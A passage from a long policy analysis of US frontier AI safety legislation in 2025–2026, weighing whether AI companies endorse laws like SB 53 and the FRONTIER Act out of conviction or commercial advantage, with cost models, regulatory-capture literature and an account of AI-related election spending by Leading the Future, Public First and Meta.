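Thezvi's position is much stronger for the largest disasters. For disasters near the legal threshold, the FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit looks too long, and an order that expired after three days unless a court extended it would cost far less. The calculation leaves out political abuse, which no estimate of average costs measures well.

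In June, the federal government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its models. thezvi appears to mean this order when he cites the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 as proof that the government can already block a model. He calls the method "ad hoc" and thinks it has permanently damaged relations with American allies. He sees this as a reason to create a formal procedure that a company can quickly challenge in court.

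The suspension may also explain why Anthropic's draft gave officials so little discretion. Bullock wrote that emergency powers and broad rulemaking are the easiest provisions for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes, so even someone who takes safety seriously might limit them. The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded more harshly that Anthropic was terrified of an executive branch that could stop it at will. Cimino's statement does not give Fable 5 as the reason.

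However, the draft would have done little to prevent another order like the one in June. That order rested on national security grounds, and Cimino said the draft did not replace the government's other national security authorities or its export controls. A president could therefore have ignored the new court procedure and used the old powers again.

The FRONTIER Act offers somewhat more protection here, despite giving the Secretary far more power. Any federal official, "including the President", must use the Act's procedure to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and the developer can sue over any other attempt. An order justified on other grounds, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals, might still escape this limit. If Anthropic's main worry was arbitrary federal action, it had reason to seek a stronger version of this clause as well as a higher standard for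 blocking a model.

### What companies mean by a federal law

Anthropic has described the federal law it wants in the most detail. It opposed a moratorium but accepts a ceiling on frontier safety rules if the federal duties are strong enough. Its draft shows that it was willing to accept less than its public condition required when bargaining with Congress. Cimino gave the practical reason that some members of Congress won't pass a safety law unless it also limits regulation. That may have been true of Congress at the time, but thezvi pointed out that the midterms were likely to weaken those members within weeks, which made it a strange time to offer them a compromise.

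OpenAI's proposal for a federal law combined preemption with voluntary cooperation in 2025 and with mandatory duties in 2026. The FRONTIER Act contains most of what OpenAI asked for in its June blueprint, including frameworks, incident reports, audits and a single national rule on frontier risks. It also gives the federal government the power to stop a model, which was not in the blueprint. The act has been before Congress since July, but OpenAI has no recorded position on it, even though Lehane said in September that the company expected to support serious bills. An endorsement would show that the company accepts the shutdown power in exchange for a national standard.

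Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have no recorded position on the act either. Google has proposed an industry-based body under federal supervision, but that proposal doesn't show whether Google would accept the version Congress is considering.

Trade associations want a federal law that replaces state laws mainly for the sake of uniformity. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective", Schruers said at the December conference, where he argued for a consistent standard across all 50 states. Trahan's new floor would not provide one, because any state could still add duties. Butler, on the same panel, thought Congress could get most of the uniformity by matching the strongest state protections. States would then have less reason to go further, and courts could resolve direct conflicts as usual.

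In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, and the whole figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The analysis counts all state AI laws, of which 131 passed in 2025, but SB 53 was the only frontier safety law enacted by the time he published it. The estimate is an argument for the broad preemption that the White House wanted. It has almost no bearing on a bill like the FRONTIER Act, which would leave most of those 131 laws in place.

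The only duties in these bills that Andreessen Horowitz accepts in its roadmap are the list of basic facts and perhaps some federal testing. A federal law on those terms would remove more duties from frontier developers than it added.

### The White House accord

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia signed an accord on AI with Trump. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and focused on measures such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. The accord left open the possibility of later regulation, while Trump encouraged the industry to police itself.

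The signatures are poor evidence that the companies wanted a binding law. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had asked Congress for mandatory rules that same month or earlier, signed the accord, but so did Meta, which had said only that it supports "balanced" regulation, and xAI, which had sued to overturn a state AI law. A company that wanted a law could treat the accord as a first step, and one that didn't could use it to argue that a law was unnecessary. Refusing would also have meant publicly turning down a president who can restrict a company's models or exports.

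The accord does show that six large companies were willing to publicly accept outside auditors, at least when nobody could penalise them for changing their minds. Nat Purser of AVERI told the Associated Press that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful, and her organisation wants the law to require audits of every frontier developer. The FRONTIER Act would already require audits of large frontier developers. A signatory that wants binding outside audits can endorse that provision by name before Congress votes on it.

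## Conviction or commercial advantage

When a company asks for a law that would bind it, critics often suspect it wants protection from competition. The company usually says it wants to prevent a catastrophe. Both can be true, and the endorsement alone doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

### Five reasons to want a law

A company may gain in five ways from a law that binds it. It may already do most of what the law requires, so complying adds little cost. Its rivals may have to spend more to comply than it does. A mild law may make a harsher one less likely. Customers, employees and investors may trust the company more if a law holds it to its promises. And the people who run it may want to prevent the harm the law addresses, even if that lowers profits.

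The company's gain from the law, *V*, is then a sum:

*V* = *R* + *H* + *T* + *P* − *C*

*R* is the business a developer wins because its rivals' costs rise more than its own, *H* is the expected saving from avoiding a harsher law, *T* is the value of the extra trust, *P* is the profit the developer would give up to prevent the harm, and *C* is the added cost of complying.

Suppose complying would cost company A $20 million a year, but it already spends $17 million of that voluntarily, so *C* is $3 million. It expects to win $4 million of business from rivals. The bill would halve a 10 per cent chance of a harsher law that would cost it $100 million more, which is worth $5 million. It values the added trust at $2 million. If it does not care about the harm, *P* is zero and the law is still worth a net $8 million to it. The table compares company A with two others, in millions of dollars a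 year.

| Company | *R* | *H* | *T* | *P* | *C* | *V* | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which doesn't care about the harm | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 8 | Endorses |
| B, which has nothing to gain commercially | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 | Endorses |
| C, which cares as much as B but has no safety programme yet | 4 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 20 | −3 | Opposes |

Someone who judged these companies by their positions would think A more concerned about safety than C, which is backwards.

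Conviction and commercial advantage also affect one another. A company that worries about a harm tends to take precautions early, so it has little left to do when a law requires them. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, two years before California required one. Complying with SB 53 would therefore cost it little, which gave it a commercial reason to endorse the bill, but it may have adopted the framework early out of conviction.

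The sum measures what the law is worth to a company, not what endorsing it is worth. If A's support raises the bill's chance of passing by five percentage points, and the law is worth $8 million to A, that increase is worth only $400,000. An endorsement can also improve a company's reputation whether or not the bill passes, and for a large company that could easily be worth more than $400,000. Once a governor has signed the bill, an endorsement can no longer help it pass, so a company mainly stands to gain reputation and influence over the next bill.

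### Why economists expect companies to seek regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He saw the state's power to prohibit, compel, and take or give money as a potential resource or threat to any industry. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his 1971 article, although people now associate the idea with him.

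Stigler overstates his case when he writes that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". A critic in ProMarket, which is published by a University of Chicago centre named after him, puts that line first among the article's weaknesses. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts that there is overwhelming evidence of private interests distorting policy, but denies that regulation is therefore always worse than the problem it addresses.

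*Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the milder view of Sam Peltzman, who developed Stigler's theory, that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition. The cost of proving to the US Food and Drug Administration that a medicine is safe and effective is much easier for large drug companies to bear than for small ones. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their fixed costs led many smaller banks to leave the market. These examples show how the rules affected small firms, but not that large drug companies or banks supported the rules for that reason.

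*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains when a company has such a reason. In its model, a large firm sets the market price and many small firms follow it. Anything that raises the small firms' costs makes them produce less, which lets the large firm charge more or sell more. The large firm gains if the price it can get for its existing output rises by more than its own average cost. It doesn't have to drive anyone out of business, and it can profit immediately, whereas a company that starts a price war must first lose money. The paper mentions mandatory product standards as a possible method, because a standard might exclude rivals while costing the large firm almost nothing.

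For example, a rule might raise the small firms' costs by $8 for each extra unit they sell and the large firm's by $1. If half of the small firms' added cost reaches the market price, the price rises by $4 and the large firm earns $3 more on each unit. If buyers can easily do without the product, perhaps only a tenth of the added cost reaches the price. The price then rises by 80 cents and the large firm loses 20 cents a unit, so it should oppose the rule.

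Salop and Scheffman cite a real example from the American coal industry, the *Pennington* case, which Oliver Williamson analysed. An industry-wide wage contract raised every company's costs, but it hurt the small companies most because they relied on labour where the dominant ones used machinery. A company may therefore rationally accept a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more.

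Unlike a wage contract, most of the duties in SB 53 impose a fixed cost. A safety framework, for example, costs about the same to write whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so it doesn't raise the cost of serving another customer, and rivals have no immediate reason to raise their prices. A fixed cost helps a large company only if the cost is high enough to drive rivals out of the market or keep new ones from entering, and rivals that the law exempts don't bear it.

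In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote that firms often want rules that give them "protection from competition, from technological change, and from losses" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2025). His examples include airline executives who missed regulated fares and medieval London weavers who benefited from a clause on cloth in Magna Carta. The title refers to laws against selling alcohol. The Independent Institute explains that bootleggers earned more when legal sellers had to close, while Baptists supported the laws because they believed alcohol was evil. The Baptists gave the laws a public justification.

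In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his theory "perhaps novel but crude". The theory is a useful warning that good arguments for a law don't show why a particular supporter wants it. But it fits frontier AI imperfectly, because one company can be both Baptist and bootlegger, and because the bootleggers profited from a law they broke. The closest equivalent in AI would be a developer that endorses a safety law because it expects vague documents to satisfy the requirements, while more careful competitors spend real money to comply. SB 53 leaves some room for that, since each developer writes its own framework.

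A company can also profit from a law that harms nobody. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. If a regulator sets suitable safety standards for both, each can rely on the other's effort, and the product may be safer and better than it would be without regulation. A weak standard that applies only to the specialist can make the product less safe, which weakens the case for Andreessen Horowitz's proposal to regulate uses instead of development. These results are theoretical, but they mean that a company with a commercial motive for endorsing a law does not necessarily have bad intentions.

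### Research on capture in AI policy

Most research on industry influence over AI policy has found companies pushing for weaker rules or none. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities, think tanks and foundations. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, and they kept the interviews anonymous so that people could talk about private dealings.

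"How Do AI Companies 'Fine-Tune' Policy?" defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. By that definition, a company that endorses a good law for selfish reasons hasn't captured anything. Most of the experts interviewed for the paper didn't think that companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence they had. The majority feared that capture would produce weak regulation or none.

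Only three people raised the possibility that companies would use AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it. A think tank executive said that developers weren't yet trying to build lasting barriers against competitors because they hadn't yet turned their models into successful products. That reason is out of date, since OpenAI and Anthropic now sell theirs on a large scale. An economist gave a more durable reason, saying that the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". A company that can raise a billion dollars to train one model can also pay to comply with regulation.

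The interviewees disagreed about why a company would support regulation. A technology policy analyst thought that some companies sincerely prioritized public health and safety. Staff at a foundation said that large companies may back a rule for political advantage when a competitor is doing something unpopular. A former congressional staffer suspected that they want to turn their existing practices into law, which saves them further spending and forces competitors "to be operating at that level". In the sum above, these motives correspond to *P*, *T*, and a combination of low *C* and high *R*. The interviews took place before any of the three state laws existed, so the experts couldn't check their predictions against actual endorsements.

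A later and larger survey supports the same conclusion. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of corporate influence and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles about the European Union's AI Act and three international summits. The most common included claims that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape, and attempts to escape existing laws on matters such as privacy and copyright. Articles about those events can't show much about American state bills, and the count depends on what journalists choose to cover. But the frequent complaints about red tape suggest that AI companies were not mainly seeking strict rules as protection from competitors.

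*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tests whether companies might gain influence by flooding officials with technical information. It analyses 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence overall than other commenters, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and law. Comments alone therefore don't seem to be how companies capture AI policy, though the study can't rule out influence through private meetings. The paper also repeats political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match what a group wanted without that group having captured the regulator. The same caution applies to SB 53, which resembles what Anthropic asked for in 2024 but also follows the advice of Newsom's working group.

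Accusations of regulatory capture can also be a lobbying tactic. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses that name for industry groups that allege "regulatory capture" to defeat a regulation. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some corporate warnings about capture, including ones from Andreessen Horowitz. Investors in challengers have as much commercial reason to allege that a law would shut out competitors as established companies have to want such a law, so these allegations need the same scrutiny as endorsements of legislation.

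In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) criticize companies that emphasize safety, arguing that safety work can itself prevent binding laws. Companies present their evaluations as rigorous science, which makes voluntary promises based on them look sufficient. When legislators propose binding tests, companies reply that the science is "nascent" and that government should help it mature first. The resulting research makes evaluations look more rigorous, which strengthens the case for relying on voluntary promises.

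Their evidence includes a 2023 OpenAI submission that urged the government to help develop risk evaluation, and Anthropic's 2024 response to SB 1047, in which Amodei called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". They also quote Anthropic's 2023 assurance to customers that its new safety policy would not "alter current uses of Claude". They compare the result to backburning, in which firefighters light a small controlled fire to stop a large one. This is mostly *H* in the sum above.

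Yew and Judge's argument is about how safety methods affect regulation. They don't claim that the methods fail or that companies adopt them in bad faith, so the argument would hold even if every engineer involved were sincere. It explains the record up to 2024 fairly well, and it helps to explain why SB 53 lets each developer choose its own tests. It explains the events of June 2026 less well. A company using the immaturity of the science to delay binding rules would have asked Congress to wait, but Anthropic asked Congress to require outside evaluation even while admitting that a mature profession of evaluators didn't exist.

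### Who pays under a $500 million threshold

Whether safety laws protect established companies depends on who has to comply. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue towards its $500 million threshold, so a small laboratory owned by a large company can't avoid the heavier duties just because its own sales are modest.

The table shows what a fixed compliance cost would take from companies of different sizes. All three costs are assumptions because public estimates of what these laws cost a developer are hard to find.

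| Annual revenue | Cost of $5 million | Cost of $20 million | Cost of $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 1 per cent | 4 per cent | 20 per cent |
| $5 billion | 0.1 per cent | 0.4 per cent | 2 per cent |
| $65 billion | 0.008 per cent | 0.03 per cent | 0.15 per cent |

A cost of $20 million a year is 4 per cent of revenue for a company at the threshold and about 0.03 per cent for a company with revenue of $65 billion, so the burden on the smaller company is 130 times as heavy. This gives the larger company a real advantage, but only over competitors that are also above the threshold.

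A startup with $50 million in revenue has none of these duties. A medium-sized challenger that has just crossed the line has the most to complain about. If its revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million, it takes on $20 million in new costs. If it keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar as profit, it needs another $100 million in revenue before it is better off than it was just below the line. A fast-growing company would get through that range in months, while a slow one might take years. A legislature could soften the jump in costs by phasing in the duties as revenue rises.

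Even for that challenger, compliance is a minor expense next to building models. The assumed $20 million is 2 per cent of a billion-dollar training run. The same expense would matter more to a company that trains a frontier model cheaply and sells it at a low margin, and competition from such a company might be particularly welcome.

Evidence from other industries is mixed. Smaller banks left the market after Dodd-Frank, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a 2017 research review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which concluded that environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. None of these cases closely matches AI regulation. SB 53 is far less demanding than drug approval because developers don't need permission to sell their products, and most environmental rules don't impose a large fixed cost on a handful of companies.

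The endorsers' requests on thresholds are also evidence that they were not seeking a moat against startups. A company that wanted one would want the law to cover startups, but Anthropic supported exempting them from SB 53's heavier duties, and OpenAI asked Newsom in 2025 to protect small developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central government regulator partly because of the risk of regulatory capture, but concedes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory moats and have more often used existing rules to their advantage.

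The $1 billion spending test in Anthropic's June 2026 framework could cover a rich newcomer with no revenue yet, the kind of rival that Anthropic might most like to slow down. But the provision also has a good safety reason, because a dangerous model is dangerous whether or not anyone has bought it. And $20 million is at most 2 per cent of such a company's research spending, so it would be a weak barrier to competition.

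Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, worries more broadly that large companies will work harder than the public to shape technical rules, because they gain a lot from favourable rules while each member of the public loses only a little. He expects companies like Google and Facebook to influence the laws meant to restrain them, and he would rather rely on general law that courts adapt case by case. On this view, a threshold that is harmless today offers little reassurance, because the companies with the most lobbyists will help to write the amendments. The record so far only partly fits this view. The late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum fine, which helped the largest companies, but they also raised the revenue threshold, which relieved medium-sized ones. Dickinson's alternative also relies on lawsuits, which deter a company much less when the possible damage exceeds everything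 it owns.

### The moat reading of OpenAI's August request

OpenAI's request that California extend SB 53 to models under development is the clearest case of an outside critic saying that a safety proposal would shield its backer from competition. Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, a company specialising in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties would push costs onto "independent model developers, smaller upstarts", which would need more safety staff, monitoring technology, internal policies and committees to review them. He said this would slow smaller developers down and protect companies like OpenAI. Kimura's criticism doesn't obviously serve his own business, which might well gain from a law requiring more control.

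His argument depends on the rules eventually applying to more companies than SB 53's heavier duties do now. If California had added the monitoring duty to the obligations of large developers, the upstarts he described would have been exempt. If it had added the duty to the incident-reporting rules, which cover frontier developers of any size, a young company with a very large model would have had to comply. His objection would then have some force, because continuous monitoring costs much more than filing an occasional report.

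The advantage to big companies also depends on how much of the cost is fixed. OpenAI said that its new safeguards took "substantial engineering work" and "meaningful compute". The engineering is largely a fixed cost, which favours big companies, but the computing cost probably grows with the size of the training run. Suppose that monitoring costs $20 million plus 1 per cent of what a company spends on development. A company spending $1 billion would pay $30 million, or 3 per cent, and a company spending $20 billion would pay $220 million, or 1.1 per cent. The smaller company's share would be nearly three times the larger company's. If the $20 million were the only cost, the shares would be 2 per cent and 0.1 per cent, a twentyfold difference.

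A different commercial explanation is more convincing. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had to improve its safeguards whatever California did, and it accepted delays to its research as a result. Large competitors that didn't do the same would gain time on it. A law that made everyone monitor models in training would remove that disadvantage and add little to OpenAI's costs. It would most affect other large developers, which are OpenAI's main competitors. The former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described the same motive.

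This would be self-interested, but that wouldn't be a reason to reject the request. A competitor would have to spend more only if it wasn't already monitoring its models properly, and the public has an interest in making it monitor them properly. The disclosure game in Anthropic's case for SB 53 has the same structure. Kimura allowed that OpenAI might benefit and that increasingly advanced models might also need these protections, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that "both of those statements can exist at the same time."

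### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A company's endorsement of a law is better evidence of conviction when its commercial interests favor opposing the law. The strongest evidence would be support for a provision that imposes costs on that company alone. Such cases are rare because laws apply to categories of companies.

In September, OpenAI proposed that developers notify any organisation whose protected systems their models break into. OpenAI was then the developer best known for such a break-in, so it had more to fear from the duty than a competitor with a clean record. But it had already disclosed the Hugging Face attack voluntarily, and the publicity would have made a future attack hard to hide. The proposal is therefore modest evidence that OpenAI wanted more than an advantage over its rivals.

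Anthropic's opposition to the liability shield in Illinois's SB 3444 may be another example of conviction, since the shield would have protected Anthropic too. But a purely commercial company might also oppose a shield if it believed that its own models were safer and that its competitors would lose more lawsuits. Anthropic's support for Massachusetts's evaluations every four months is ambiguous in the same way. Anthropic would have to pay for them and risk embarrassing findings, but it may expect to do better than its competitors.

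The proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws helps test whether a company supported mild laws only to prevent harsher ones. Such a company should have welcomed the moratorium, which would have stopped states from enforcing either kind. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed it in June 2025, three months before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, so fear of harsher state laws can't explain much of Anthropic's position that year.

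OpenAI's record better fits the motive of seeking the mildest law available. It asked for federal preemption in 2025, backed a common state model once large states were going to regulate anyway, and recommended the Illinois law when Massachusetts considered a stronger one. Its June 2026 proposal for mandatory federal evaluations is harder to explain this way because none of the three state laws required such evaluations, though OpenAI may have expected Congress or the states to demand them soon.

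Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and OpenAI accepted audits in Illinois while the outcome was still uncertain. OpenAI's support for SB 53, Meta's praise for it and OpenAI's endorsement of four California bills in September 2026 came later in the process, when support had almost no downside, so they are weaker evidence of conviction.

Beliefs that people expressed before they had a company to protect are also informative. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, complained that most efforts to govern AI were self-regulation and proposed "global regulatory markets", in which private regulators would compete under government supervision. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, so his interest in regulation can't have begun as a way to protect Anthropic's market share. But a founder's early views don't determine what a company does once investors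 have put billions of dollars into it. Investors can insist on profit, which may prevent executives from accepting a costly rule they would otherwise accept.

The desire to be trusted is the hardest commercial motive to rule out for Anthropic. A company known for safety can gain customers and recruits from almost any pro-safety position, including an expensive one, so this motive can explain nearly everything that conviction can. To tell the two apart, one has to look at what the company does when it doesn't expect customers and recruits to find out.

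The draft federal bill that leaked in October 2026 is the best example on record. Anthropic had been showing it privately to congressional offices. The draft was weaker than the company's published framework, which suggests that Anthropic's public position overstated what it would settle for. Yet the draft still included binding duties, continuing outside evaluation and a court's power to halt Anthropic's own models. Anthropic had little reason to offer those terms in private if it cared only about its reputation, but a wish to avoid stricter state laws could explain them. The draft would also have replaced state rules on frontier risk, and members of Congress were unlikely to grant that without concessions.

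## Election spending and lobbying compared with public statements

Political spending is another check on a company's public statements, though the donor is often not the company. Companies, their executives and staff, and their investors have all spent money to influence AI laws. A company's own donation is good evidence of what it wants. An executive's donation shows only what one influential person wants, and investors may want things that the companies they invest in don't.

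Most of the election money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Both of the large AI networks also include a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may take part in politics without having to name its donors.

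### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. It promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, and to oppose politicians who support such policies (Fortune, 2025). It wants one national framework for AI.

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its FEC filing for 2025, lists very few donors. Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million on 22 August, attributed equally to its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million on 12 September. OpenAI itself is not listed as a donor. Perplexity, an AI search company, gave $100,000. Receipts, including bank interest, came to $50.3 million.

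The group advertised a much larger figure, $125 million, which according to NOTUS (2026) also covers affiliated super PACs and nonprofits. Fox News' *AI power players pour cash into competitive primaries* (2026) calls the money "commitments", so some of it may not have arrived yet. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the claimed total was above $140 million by April 2026. In July, Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks political spending by technology companies, counted $75.8 million in the network's three main super PACs, so the public could trace only a little over half of the claimed total.

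The network copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent heavily on candidates of both parties in 2024. The network's Democratic arm is Think Big, and its Republican arm is American Mission. It often spent on contested primaries in seats that one party usually holds, where the primary largely decides who goes to Congress. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* describes a plan to spend $1.5 million in three such Republican districts, in Georgia, Montana and Iowa.

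The advertisements often had little to do with AI. The strategy was to talk about whatever would appeal to voters, such as immigration or economic opportunity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The Texas Tribune (2026) found that in Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China". Gober won his primary, but his voters weren't deciding whether federal or state law should govern AI.

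### Public First

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead the rival network, Public First, which backs candidates who favour stricter rules. It consists of a nonprofit, Public First Action, and three super PACs: one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. On 30 June 2026 the nonprofit said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

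Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million of company money in February and another $20 million in July. In February Anthropic (2026) said it wanted the group to promote transparency duties, a federal framework, export controls on AI chips, and rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also opposed overriding state laws "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". In July Anthropic (2026) stated that the group may not use either donation to influence an election. Some early coverage, such as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), had presented the first gift as campaign money.

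This restriction may not keep Anthropic's money from helping candidates. Suppose a group plans to spend $20 million on public education and $40 million on elections, then receives $20 million that it may spend only on education. It can move its own $20 million from education to elections without breaking the terms. If it had planned no education work, the gift would pay for new education work and free no money for elections. Public education is part of Public First Action's mission, so Anthropic's gifts probably freed some money for elections, but outsiders can't tell how much.

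Anthropic's share of the funding is smaller than some reports suggest. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) attributes half of the $80 million to the company. The group announced that total before Anthropic's second gift, when the company had given at most a quarter of it. After the second gift, the total was at least $100 million, so Anthropic's share was at most 40 per cent.

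Executives and staff gave separately to the network's main super PAC, which had raised $4.91 million by the end of September, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Amodei gave $1 million of his own money, and four other Anthropic employees gave about $2.15 million between them. Employees of Google and OpenAI also contributed, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), so people at OpenAI have funded both sides of this contest.

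Much more of the election money came through the nonprofit, Public First Action. In the second quarter of 2026 it sent nearly $10 million to the network's Democratic super PAC, three times what the main super PAC sent. Public records list the nonprofit as the source of that money but don't identify its donors. This is lawful, and Leading the Future has a nonprofit too, but the lack of disclosure is awkward for a network that campaigns for transparency.

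Public First tended to choose candidates with a record on AI. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, they included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53; Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law; and Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. Public First also backed Republicans, including Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has proposed legislation on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks.

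### Meta's state committees

Meta spent company money and concentrated on state elections. It put $45 million into a committee called the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million into a California group. Two newer committees, one for each party, began with races in Texas and Illinois. In Illinois, the money went to at least four state legislative races. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* links the campaign to Meta's worry about a patchwork of state AI rules and notes that state races are fairly cheap to influence.

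Meta's spending shows a much stronger interest in state AI policy than its few public statements on the frontier laws do. The spending doesn't show which policies worry Meta, because some of the same states were considering limits on data centres. In California, Meta's group spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra for governor, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026). Becerra won and has since promised "real shutdown authority" over AI models, so Meta evidently didn't choose its candidates by their position on shutdown powers.

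The table lists the main gifts by donor. Andreessen Horowitz's total combines its 2025 gift with later ones. The firm's two founders had each given $25 million by November 2026, according to *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026).

| Donor | Whose money | Recipient | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Company | Its own state committees | $65 million, of which it took back $25 million |
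| Anthropic | Company | Public First Action | $40 million, not for elections |
| Perplexity | Company | Leading the Future | $100,000 |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Executive and spouse | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Dario Amodei | Executive | Public First PAC | $1 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Investor | Leading the Future | $50 million |

Some of these donors gave far more to other political causes. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports totals of $116 million from Andreessen and Horowitz and $50 million from the Brockmans, mostly to support Republicans. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, put more than $445 million into the election, about half of it to help Republicans in Texas. General donations to a party are weak evidence of a donor's views on safety frameworks or audits.

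### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, an author of New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future's network spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from FEC records that the total was slightly lower, at $21.3 million, and made up 42 per cent of the two networks' spending on primaries.

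CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that Leading the Future supports the final version of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul had weakened. According to the article, the group opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stronger version.

Bores's loss to Micah Lasher doesn't show whether the attacks worked, because his result depended on at least three things that nobody can observe separately: how well he would have done without any AI money, the effect of the attacks, and the effect of the support. A candidate who finishes with 35 per cent might have started at 40, lost 8 points to the attacks and gained 3 from the support. He might also have started at 25, gained 4 points because the attacks made him better known, and gained 6 from the support.

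Bores believed the attacks were helping him. In February he told CNN that constituents had first heard of him from the super PAC's text messages (Common Dreams, *Meta Drops $65 Million on Super PACs to Back Pro-AI Candidates*, 2026). After the vote, Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the backlash had brought Bores "within a few thousand votes" of the seat (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Both men had an interest in saying so. Bores lost even though he had nearly twice as much outside AI money behind him as against him, so the side with more money does not always win.

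His defeat also did little to make Congress friendlier to the industry, because Lasher campaigned on AI safety too. But the attacks may have had another purpose. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, who thought that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" legislators into keeping quiet about AI. Such a campaign succeeds if other legislators back down, whether or not its target loses.

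There is little sign that the industry's election spending achieved its aim. Wiener and Rutinel won seats in Congress in November, and Doug Fiefia, whose Utah bill the White House had opposed, won election to the state Senate. Public First Action said it raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, and its organisers attributed the donations to anger at the industry's spending.

### What the November results show

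According to Bloomberg's count, Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won and two were in races not yet called. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million, and Public First said it had spent more than $63 million.

The success rates of 85 and 59 per cent don't show that Leading the Future spent its money better. Suppose the groups' money has no effect, and every candidate has a 98 per cent chance of winning in a safe seat and a 25 per cent chance in a hard race. A group that backs 40 candidates in safe seats and 8 in hard races should expect about 41 winners out of 48, or 85 per cent. A group that backs 8 in safe seats and 9 in hard races should expect about 10 out of 17, or 59 per cent.

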